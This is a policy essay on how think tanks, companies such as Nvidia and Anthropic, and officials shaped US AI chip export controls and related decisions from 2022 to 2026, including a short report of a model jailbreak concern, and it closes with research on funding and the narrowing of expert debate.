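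Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, described the incentive to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* calls cooperation with China "anathema" to many people in American industry and government. Both are critics of the racing story, so they may exaggerate, but the reaction to Senator Bernie Sanders supports them. When he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

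Doubters do reach officials, but usually as experts on China and seldom as advocates of stopping. Chan testified to Congress, and Sheehan answers questions from officials in Washington. Huang has much greater access. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice during the few weeks Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Huang still had to answer to a Senate committee that disliked his sales to China, which shows that the government is divided on chips.

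The administration has also left some room for cooperation with China. After Sanders's event, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But that same spring the White House was considering official talks with Beijing on AI, with Bessent in charge. MacCarthy (2026) welcomed the planned dialogue in July as an "off-ramp" from the contest.

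## Did these ties shape particular policy decisions?

People from think tanks did much to shape two important decisions under Biden. Former CSET researchers in the White House argued for the first chip controls, and RAND helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. Under Trump, people with the same connections have had much less success against officials and executives closer to the president. Five decisions between October 2022 and November 2026 show this change, though the public record of each leaves out most of what officials said to one another.

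### How the October 2022 chip controls began

Ben Buchanan described the origin of the controls at a public event in December 2024. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he and colleagues including Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire had concluded that progress in AI depended increasingly on compute. They thought the United States was in an "extraordinarily strong" position because it and a few partners, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, dominated the supply chain for advanced chips. They therefore wanted to stop selling China the chips it would use to modernise its military. Buchanan gave "a ton of credit" to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and to Biden for hearing out "a bunch of tech folks" and then acting.

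Buchanan and Chhabra had both worked at CSET, and Buchanan had made the same argument in print before he joined the government. His paper *The AI Triad* described computing power as one of the three ingredients of AI, along with data and algorithms, and he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power mattered more than data. The public record offers no clearer case of a think tank's idea becoming a federal rule, since Buchanan published the idea and later helped to carry it out.

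The influence of CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, on the rule is much harder to trace. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan called for the United States to keep, in Buchanan's paraphrase, "as large of a lead as possible" in computing, biology and clean energy. Open Philanthropy had warned against the single-minded pursuit of such a lead when it explained why it was creating CSET. If it hoped to steer policy through the centre's staff, the resulting policy was close to one it had said it feared.

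Officials also had reasons for the controls that did not come from CSET. Trump's first administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and a year later it restricted foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, said Biden went further than Trump but used some of the same policy tools. Allen also said the legal case for the 2022 rule rested on the Chinese military's use of American chips, including for nuclear weapons work, and that anyone could check this in procurement records. Buchanan agreed that those facts were indisputable and "kind of all you need".

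Allen then asked whether the officials had also been thinking about frontier AI, which the rule's legal text did not give as a reason. Buchanan said he had long been convinced of its importance, but he had not discussed this with the others and would not speak for them. The rule came out weeks before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were thinking about frontier AI. Its public justification may therefore leave out part of the motive, and only some of the people who approved the rule may have shared that part.

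Buchanan's account has limits as evidence. He was proud of the policy, and he was talking to a friend he had met around 2016, when both were writing about AI at Harvard's Belfer Center. He mentioned "a lot of bureaucratic process" but named nobody who objected, so it is unclear what officials at Commerce or the intelligence agencies changed or resisted. He also left the controls on chipmaking equipment, a large part of the rule, to "other experts". He did not work on the December 2024 rule in which Commerce extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

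The CSET alumni probably made the controls come earlier and focus more on AI. They are less likely to be the reason the US controlled advanced chips at all, given what Trump had already done to Huawei and what officials knew about China's military.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It dealt mostly with safety and the government's own use of AI, but Section 4 required companies developing sufficiently powerful models to give the government records of their training and the results of safety tests. It also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, an early attempt to address remote access.

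RAND helped to write Biden's executive order on AI. Matheny acknowledged this a few days before Biden signed it, according to a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent him on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). How much RAND wrote is disputed. Its spokesperson said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Both accounts could be accurate if the White House rewrote what it received.

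Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, added his own argument that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee. The match is good evidence that RAND and the White House agreed, but weaker evidence of which one influenced the other. Alstott testified on September 19, less than six weeks before the signing. By then White House staff had probably settled much of the text, and he may have been recommending steps he knew the president was about to take.

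Cruz also made mistakes in the letter. He called Matheny "one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, citing a September 2023 company announcement, but Matheny had reportedly left the trust nine months before Cruz wrote. Cruz also described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has never been.

Cruz had the dates wrong, but he had found a real overlap, because Matheny was still an Anthropic trustee in October 2023, when RAND was helping with the order. The letter also mentions Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND who sat on OpenAI's board until that November. So two people with posts at RAND were helping to govern two of the companies that would have to report under Section 4. RAND had also received $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year for its work on the risks of advanced AI. None of this shows that McCauley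 worked on the drafts, or that Matheny shaped them to suit Anthropic.

It is also hard to say whether the order helped those companies. Cruz argued that it would discourage innovation and protect established developers. Section 4 put its heaviest duties on those developers, but a large company can usually afford a compliance department more easily than a small one. Buchanan told the CSIS audience that the administration had taken "a light touch" and that companies shared models with the government's AI Safety Institute voluntarily. They did share models voluntarily, but the reports under Section 4 were compulsory.

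Cruz objected almost a year after the signing, and much of his letter concerned misinformation research that RAND had done for the Department of Homeland Security. He accused the Biden administration of using AI rules to control speech. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the order in detail, name everyone who had worked on it, and identify any staff who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. Full answers would settle most of the open questions about RAND's role, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

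RAND's success ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Nvidia and the reversals of 2025

The Trump administration next dropped the AI diffusion rule, then approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and later its H200. Nvidia had wanted all three decisions. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, traces the argument through public statements. In May 2025, at a trade show in Taipei, Jensen Huang called export controls "a failure" that had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. In July, Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home.

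Lutnick's remark closely resembles Huang's case for selling. Huang met Trump at the White House in July, days before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, and reportedly convinced both Trump and Lutnick. No think tank president is known to have had comparable access that year.

Supporters of tight controls used other connections, with little result. The Washington Examiner notes that the administration abandoned the diffusion rule even though Anthropic had sent a letter urging it to keep Biden's chip controls.

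The opponents of chip sales did better in Congress. In autumn 2025 the Senate took up Jim Banks's amendment to the annual defence bill, which would give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia, which could have sold up to $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year, told Republicans that the idea came from left-wing "AI doomers". Banks presented it as an "America First" measure, and Nvidia's argument baffled some of the Republicans who supported the amendment.

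Nvidia campaigned against a bill on chip exports by linking it to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the early funding for AI safety. It hoped the association would make Republicans distrust the bill. The charge had some basis, since Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. But many other senators also wanted the measure, and Banks, a China hawk, would not have needed persuading. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill. Congress left it out of the final text in December, the same month Trump approved exports of the H200.

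Huang may not have caused Nvidia's victories. The diffusion rule had other powerful opponents, including cloud companies and several allied governments that it had put in its lower tiers. The administration had announced before Huang's speech in Taipei that it would drop the rule. Trump was also negotiating with Beijing over trade. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, China had cut off supplies of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, to strengthen its position. If Trump wanted a truce with China and a 25% share of the proceeds, he might have approved the sales without hearing from Huang.

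Beijing then took away most of what Huang's lobbying had won for Nvidia. Chinese regulators, reportedly insulted by Lutnick's talk of addiction, pressed companies to stop ordering the H20. They also restricted purchases of the H200 after Washington had approved them. Croucher notes that H200 shipments to China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in one quarter of 2026.

### The controls on Anthropic's own models

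In June 2026 the administration used export controls against one of the strongest advocates of such controls. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government review their most advanced models before release. The review was officially voluntary, but *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

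The administration carried out that threat ten days later, on June 12. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, the company switched off both models for all its customers. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions.

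The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, so a close business tie brought Anthropic trouble instead of protection. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the government that his company had found a possible jailbreak. Amazon's stake gave it a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes the warning more credible. But Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, which is a reason for some doubt.

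Dario Amodei reached senior officials easily, speaking to Lutnick, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in a series of tense calls over about a day. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that the White House had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Amodei's arguments did not persuade Cairncross or Bessent. An official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

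Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that less capable models could do the same things, and that no developer could release anything if the government applied this standard to everyone. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took a similar view in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, writing that the models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt the people who defend computer systems. The controls also angered politicians abroad. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. David Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, supported the administration but said Anthropic should be able to resolve the problem easily.

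The controls were temporary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that they had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Other departments therefore had almost no formal opportunity to object. The directive did not detail the security concern, and neither Amazon's findings nor the National Security Agency's opinion of them is public, so outsiders can't judge whether officials overreacted or whether the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic made it less patient. According to HSF Kramer, officials were also reported to be intervening in the release of OpenAI's latest models, which is some evidence that hostility toward Anthropic was not the only motive.

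The episode is a useful test of what lobbying can achieve, because Anthropic was spending heavily at the time. According to federal disclosures cited in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and export controls were among the main subjects. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone was outspending Nvidia on lobbying by then.

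Its in-house lobbyists also had ties to both parties. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* names Rachel Appleton, a Justice Department lawyer under Biden, and Mary Croghan, a former senior Republican judiciary committee aide who had also worked in the White House. None of this prevented the order of June 12, though it may have helped shorten it.

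Lobbying disclosures record subjects, spending and the bodies a company contacted, but not what its lobbyists asked for. They therefore would not distinguish Anthropic's long campaign for chip controls from its sudden interest in escaping controls on its own models. Anthropic had already listed export controls for the first quarter, before the government restricted its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Those earlier conversations were therefore probably about chips.

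### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Congress had been trying to close the remote-access gap for some time before BIS did. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and the House passed it. By late August 2026 a small group inside the administration was working on a rule for the same purpose, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the rule as a cut-down version of Biden's diffusion rule and said industry was expected to see it as early as September.

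Industry had to wait until November. By then, a scandal had broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China, which the company strongly denies. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after scrutiny of his ties to a woman who used to run Megaspeed.

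The dispute inside the administration was over why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Caputo and Curi report from unnamed sources that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that Marco Rubio's staff had drafted a memo on the company, which Lutnick received. When deputies from other departments raised the subject with Kessler, he reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." The sources say Lutnick feared the trade war with China would escalate. Commerce had added no company to the list for more than a year.

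Bessent confirmed part of this to CNBC, saying that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen". He did not deny reports of tension with Lutnick (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

His explanation does not quite fit the written procedure, which lets a majority of the committee that controls the list outvote Commerce. The trade representative has no seat on the committee. Export regulations include the Treasury where appropriate, but BIS's description of the committee calls it a non-voting adviser. If the Treasury had a vote in this case, it could have joined State and Defense to make three votes out of five, enough to overrule Commerce. If it did not, State and Defense would also have needed Energy's vote. Either the four agencies that supported listing Megaspeed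 lacked a majority on the committee, or Commerce, which chairs it, never let the matter come to a vote.

The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened. Commerce gave a different account in a joint statement with the Justice Department, summarised in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). According to the statement, Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over. The statement does not say whether Commerce's inquiry continued after the handover, so it does not refute the Times report. It also does not explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List.

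Cabinet members' involvement in a single company's case is a change. Buchanan said in 2024 that Biden's White House stayed out of investigations of particular companies, as he thought it should. By 2026 the Treasury secretary was discussing such an investigation on television. Commerce also moved much faster in some cases than in others. The government restricted Anthropic's models about a day after its calls with Amodei, while the Megaspeed question was still open after a year.

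BIS released the remote-access rule on November 16, four days after Huang's resignation. Its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies rarely disown their own work so openly, and BIS may have been blaming the other two or trying to avoid blame itself. Shortly before the release, The Information had reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that Commerce was finalising the rule and that this might help it answer its critics. Commerce's staff may well have done more of the work than the department wanted to admit to Beijing, since Trump left for Asia on the day of the release and expected to meet Xi Jinping there.

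Officials were already writing the rule in August, so the scandal cannot have created it, but it may have determined when the rule came out, and possibly some of its contents. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule appeared amid predictions of intense congressional oversight, and that some of its changes were generally expected and others were not. The rule adds licence requirements for five countries, citing the risk of diversion. The five include Singapore and Malaysia, the two countries in the Megaspeed case. But officials had worried about smuggling through both for years, so this part may also have been in the August draft.

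The two secretaries' differences went beyond policy. Caputo and Curi report that the two men had both wanted to run the Treasury before Trump chose Bessent, and had clashed over tariffs since. Trump declined to take sides in public. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it."

By November 23, Huang, who had done the most of any executive to loosen the chip controls, was back as chief executive of the company they affected most. NPR covered his return in *Ex-White House AI advisor weighs in on national security* (Smith, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026), a radio interview about the controls with Buchanan, who had helped to start them.

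### When connections helped

The five decisions had different winners, and the advocates' access to senior officials explains more of the results than their think tank ties do.

| Decision | Main advocates | Their access | Known opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Buchanan, Chhabra, McGuire | Worked in the White House | None named |
| AI executive order, October 2023 | White House staff, with help from RAND | RAND supplied drafts on request or by invitation | Cruz, after the signing |
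| Chip sales, 2025 | Huang, Lutnick, Sacks | Huang met Trump; the others worked for him | Anthropic, Banks, Warren |
| Controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Cairncross, Bessent and other officials | Senior posts in the administration | Anthropic, nearly 80 security experts |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Treasury, National Security Council | Senior posts in the administration | None named; Commerce disclaimed authorship |

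People had much more influence over policy when they held government posts than when they only knew officials. Chhabra and Buchanan got the chip policies they wanted while they worked for Biden. In June 2026 Chhabra, who had led export control policy for the White House, was working for the company that the government restricted, and he could not prevent the restriction despite his expertise. The pattern was similar on the investors' side. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were in the White House when Trump approved the H20 and H200 chips. By the time the remote-access rule appeared, Sacks had left, and Krishnan had been due to leave in June.

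Access to the president outweighed think tank ties in 2025, when Huang had it and the supporters of tight controls did not. It was less decisive in November 2026. Trump was friendly enough with Huang to phone him during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, yet the administration issued a rule that threatened sales of Nvidia's chips to data centres across South-East Asia. Bessent and Rubio could reach the president as easily as Huang could, and they had their departments to help them. An executive's access seems to matter most when no one of equal rank is arguing the other side.

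Lobbying spending predicted policy outcomes poorly. Anthropic outspent Nvidia on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and ended that quarter under an export control order. But lobbying budgets exclude much of a company's influence, such as the time its chief executive spends lobbying in person and its effect on a president when its shares make up a large part of the stock market.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of the ties from the effect of a change of government. Most of the think tanks' contacts in the White House were Biden appointees who left on January 20, 2025, so the think tanks may have lost that year only because Trump had different advisers and wanted a deal with China. In none of the five cases did an administration with former CSET or RAND staff in senior posts overrule the think tanks, which would be much better evidence that such ties are weak.

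All five cases are also announced decisions, so they leave out decisions not to act, which usually produce no rule, press release or date. The one prominent example, the year in which Commerce added nobody to the Entity List, became public mainly because angry officials told reporters. The cases also leave out individual export licences, which BIS decides on confidentially. A company's contacts in government could matter more for licences than in any of the five cases, because few outsiders would know there was anything to object to.

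## Did the network narrow the debate, or did agreement create the network?

Sharing funders and employers may have led people in this network to think alike, or they may have formed those ties because they already agreed. What Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra wrote before their career moves mostly suggests that the agreement came first, although critics of the network usually assume that the ties did. Choosing people who already agree can also limit what officials hear.

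### The narrowing argument, step by step

The argument that the ties narrowed the debate has five steps.

1. AI companies, think tanks and government offices share many funders, staff and advisers.
2. These ties carry money, jobs and reputation.
3. Money, jobs and reputation go more readily to people with certain views.
4. People with other views lose access to officials or never get it.
5. Officials therefore hear fewer options.

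If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only about a one in three chance of being right.

How closely connected the network appears depends heavily on who counts the ties and how, but grant records and careers clearly show that the ties involve money and jobs. Grantees also sometimes work together. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that IAPS had been coordinating with CNAS and that money from Open Philanthropy supported both. Some of the new AI groups in Washington that year wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China.

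Most of the evidence that funders reward particular views comes from subjects other than AI and China. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article about AI and biological risks, Nancy Connell said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe issues as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant in 2016. Other researchers spoke to Politico only anonymously, because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. Their fear does not show that any funder would have punished them, but it kept them from criticising the funders openly. No account has come to light of a researcher losing a grant over export controls.

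### Pressure to sound tough on China

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) tested whether foreign policy professionals exaggerate their toughness on China. In 2023 they emailed 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and other nongovernmental organisations, and 495 took the survey. A random half had to type their names before answering, while the rest were promised anonymity. If people sound tougher in public than they are in private, those who gave their names should have given tougher answers.

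Across the whole sample, respondents who gave their names answered much like those who did not. But 108 people, or 22%, said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Within that group, those who gave their names took tougher positions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. For example, they were more likely to call China an enemy and to want the United States to contain it quickly. Of 75 written descriptions of pressure, 60 were about pressure to be more critical of China. About 34% of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16% of the most confrontational quarter.

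The result for the pressured group is weaker evidence than the result for the whole sample. Cerny and Truex had not planned that comparison, and the question about pressure came at the end, so having to give a name may have affected who reported feeling pressure. Only 6.3% of the people they contacted took part, and only 31 participants called themselves Republicans. The survey did not ask about AI, and it missed people who had already left the field, possibly because of the pressure.

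Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 professionals, and few admitted to stating views they did not hold. More often they began by acknowledging the threat from China and then argued for a milder policy, a habit Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". If AI specialists do the same, some who write about winning the race may have private doubts about it. Officials and the specialists themselves would then hear more agreement than there is.

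Some interviewees had given up hope of serving in government because of their views or previous work. One described a few people at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, as "socially marginalized". Critics can still publish, but that does not mean they can get meetings with officials. Saeed (2021), for example, wrote in *War on the Rocks*, a magazine for national security professionals, that the export and investment controls of Trump's first term were counterproductive.

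The last two steps of the argument fail for chip sales. Jensen Huang opposes tight controls and has had better access to the president than any think tank head. Congress has also heard both sides. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) covers a House hearing at which Helen Toner of CSET said the controls had at least "the signs of being a huge success". The argument is more plausible for racing China, which people with access to officials seldom question.

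### Four other explanations

At least four other explanations could account for the agreement, the ties or both.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Funders and employers choose people who already agree with them | People hold much the same views before and after they take a grant or job |
| China's conduct persuaded people independently | Views also harden among people with no ties to the network, including the public |
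| Politicians in both parties made restraint costly | People hide their doubts whoever funds them, and speak more freely once they no longer want a government job |
| Very few people had the expertise | The same people keep getting jobs whatever their views, and less often once others have trained |

Agreement may have created the network, but funders could still have narrowed the debate by choosing which experts to support. Suppose that 100 chip specialists split 60 to 40 in favour of tight controls, and a foundation pays 20 of them to work in Washington. If it picks 18 supporters and two opponents, officials who listen only to those 20 will hear a 90 to 10 split. Nobody has changed their mind or censored themselves, but officials hear much less disagreement than exists among the specialists.

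### What Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra said before they moved

In March 2018, ten months before Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to create CSET, Jason Matheny was running the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. *Intel research chief wants to maintain 'healthy' U.S. lead over China* (Bertuca, 2018) reports that he called the American lead over China in AI "healthy" and said the United States tended to be "alarmist" about other countries' technology. A longer account, *IARPA Reaching Out to Nontraditional Industry* (2018), adds that he thought America's universities and start-ups gave it an advantage. Open Philanthropy also thought officials worried too much about technological superiority, so it seems to have funded someone whose instincts it already shared.

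Matheny sounded much the same after 20 months at CSET. He told the House Budget Committee in September 2020 that the United States led on most measures and that "imitating China is not a winning strategy" (Matheny 2020, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*). He also wanted the United States and its allies to enforce joint export controls on chipmaking equipment, and cited a paper co-published by CSET. If that position was new to him, he more likely got it from his own researchers than from a funder that distrusted the pursuit of superiority. A network can still change someone's mind through colleagues.

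Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote that paper, was himself cautious about controls. In the February 2020 CSET brief *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) warned of serious risks if democracies lost their lead in AI, but described export controls as complicated tools that required a careful balance of interests.

Ben Buchanan set out his position in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2020, before he joined the White House. He suggested that the United States consider restricting exports of chips or of the equipment that makes them, and thought limits on equipment were the most promising option because China would find equipment harder to replace. But he warned that controls might have "diminishing marginal returns", because without Western competition China might build a stronger industry of its own. Daniel Castro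 and Huang make much the same argument against the controls today.

In government he championed the controls on chips and left those on equipment to other experts. His goal had not changed, but he had become more willing to use the method he had doubted. His new job may have contributed to that change, or he may have learned more about Chinese chipmaking. The article can't show whether CSET had influenced him earlier, because the centre already listed the article on its website.

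Tarun Chhabra's view of China is the easiest to trace, and he held it well before he joined the White House or Anthropic. In February 2019, a month after Open Philanthropy recommended the CSET grant, he published a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *The China challenge, democracy, and U.S. grand strategy*. He argued that China might threaten democracy more than the Soviet Union had, because its authoritarianism was more flexible, its economy more dynamic and its surveillance technology far better. President Eisenhower's planners had believed that time favoured the United States in the Cold War, but Chhabra warned that it might not against China. In an interview that October, *The Challenge of China*, he called China "the most significant grand strategic challenge" facing the United States.

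His reasons for urgency did change. In 2019 he worried about AI mainly as a tool of surveillance and social control. By 2025 he was citing a forecast by his new employer, Anthropic, that transformative AI was near. Of the three men, he moved most clearly towards an employer's view. But AI had improved greatly in those six years, and many people who never worked for Anthropic also came to expect more from it.

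Appearing together did not guarantee lasting agreement either. In June 2019 Chhabra and Ryan Hass both took part in a Brookings interview, *Rethinking US-China Competition*. A few years later, some of Cerny and Truex's interviewees named Hass as a leading critic of the dominant view of China.

All this fits selection better than conversion, as does David Sacks's consistent support for light regulation. But these are a few prominent people, not a random sample, and anyone who changed position quietly would be much harder to find. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar may be a better test, because he questioned the idea of a race before he joined Anthropic's staff. If he now starts to promote it, his public position will have changed after he moved, though a company's chief representative to governments may not always be giving a personal opinion.

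### The turn against China came first

American policy was hardening before CSET could have had much effect. Buchanan noted that the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* credits Trump with identifying chipmaking equipment as a problem in 2019. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that Trump's first White House adopted a hawkish policy faster than the foreign policy establishment did. The Biden administration then expanded Trump's export controls, as FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

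China's conduct helps to explain the agreement. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) described an emerging consensus that the policy of drawing China into the international system had failed, as China became more repressive at home and more assertive abroad. Ordinary Americans have no stake in think tank grants, yet their views of China reached a record low in 2024, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low*. But politicians and the media also influence public opinion, so this shift may not have been independent of the policy debate.

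Distrust of China does not by itself lead to any particular policy. About 86% of Cerny and Truex's respondents had an unfavourable opinion of China, but only 34% agreed that the United States must act quickly to contain it, and 78% wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns. (The last two figures come from the anonymous group, weighted to correct for the shortage of Republicans.) China's conduct can therefore explain why people see a problem, but not why so many officials and companies chose to respond by racing.

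Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, also found less agreement than people in Washington often assume. They surveyed 1,270 former senior officials, think tank researchers and academics in December 2022, two months after the first AI chip controls. They concluded that the evidence for a consensus was weak, both in how threatening people found China and in how they reacted to its attempts at reassurance. One question asked how far the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, threatened American interests. But someone who sees little danger in a Chinese-built port in Africa may still want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military.

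Voicing doubts about a hard line on China was politically risky for people in many organisations. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees called harshness on China a "no-lose proposition" for anyone running for office, and others said that people who hoped to serve in government chose their words more carefully. That fits the political explanation, but it also fits the narrowing argument, since a government job is one of the rewards available through the network. Comparing people with different funders would help to separate the two explanations, but Cerny and Truex did not report results by funder. Trump's approval of the H20 and H200 sales shows that a president can defy this political pressure.

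Officials who wanted advice on AI and chips also had few experts to consult. Buchanan complained in 2020 that policymakers treated computing power as a "boring commodity". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Politico that groups such as Open Philanthropy had begun building a network on AI risk when the subject "wasn't on anyone's radar". But a shortage of experts gives more power to whoever pays to train the next ones, so this explanation is partly compatible with the argument that the network narrowed the debate.

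### Research on donors, elites and groups

The closest parallel to a dispute over AI companies' donations concerns nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed people in the field and examined the funding of 45 of the world's leading think tanks. Effectively all of them took money from defence contractors in the nuclear business or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that this funding had "real effects on intellectual freedom".

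That conclusion rests on the interviews, because almost everyone in the sample takes the money, leaving no unfunded group for comparison. Interviews can show that researchers felt constrained, but not how much their published work would have differed otherwise. The finding is also hard to apply to AI, because a company that builds nuclear weapon systems profits directly from deterrence, whereas Coefficient Giving's main donors would gain from chip controls only indirectly, through their charity's reported Anthropic shares. Nvidia's donations to ITIF are a closer match to the nuclear case.

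*Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman 2023) counted the think tanks that journalists cited in articles about American arms and the war in Ukraine. The great majority of mentions went to think tanks whose funders profit from military spending. Freeman did not try to show that the money caused the think tanks' positions. The Quincy Institute, which published the study, opposes much of that military spending and competes with the same think tanks for attention, but this does not make the counts less useful. It would be easy to do a similar count of who gets quoted on AI chips.

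RAND's dependence on federal agencies raises the same question about government funding. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* found that the US government had given American think tanks at least $1.49 billion directly since 2019, including $1.4 billion to RAND.

The political scientist Patrick Porter has made the best-known argument that an elite limited debate without anyone paying for its opinions. Porter (2018), in *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed*, asks why the United States kept trying to remain the dominant military power after the Cold War. He attributes this to habit, arguing that experts who move among government, think tanks, universities and companies came to treat American dominance as common sense and any alternative as foolish. In a Belfer Center policy brief, he tests this explanation on Bill Clinton's presidency and the first 18 months of Donald Trump's.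 Both promised change but mostly kept the old strategy. Officials argued about how to stay dominant but not about whether to.

Porter has only two cases, and other causes could have produced the same result. He acknowledges that Congress and America's allies also wanted continuity. Presidents may also have kept the strategy because they thought it worked. Porter's claim is hard to disprove, because he can count almost any change short of giving up dominance as a change of method. Peter Feaver and Hal Brands published a response to him in *Correspondence* (2019), and Rebecca Friedman Lissner published another there.

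Porter's account explains the goal of racing China better than it explains chip controls. A habit should be slow to change, but Trump approved, blocked and again approved chip sales within a few years, while the goal of staying ahead of China survived each reversal. Porter also predicted in War on the Rocks' *Crisis and Conviction* that a bolder second-term Trump might hire less experienced outsiders who shared his views. Trump brought in technology investors, and they changed the policy on chips but not the goal. But the idea of an AI race is much newer than that of American military dominance, so it has had far less time to become a habit.

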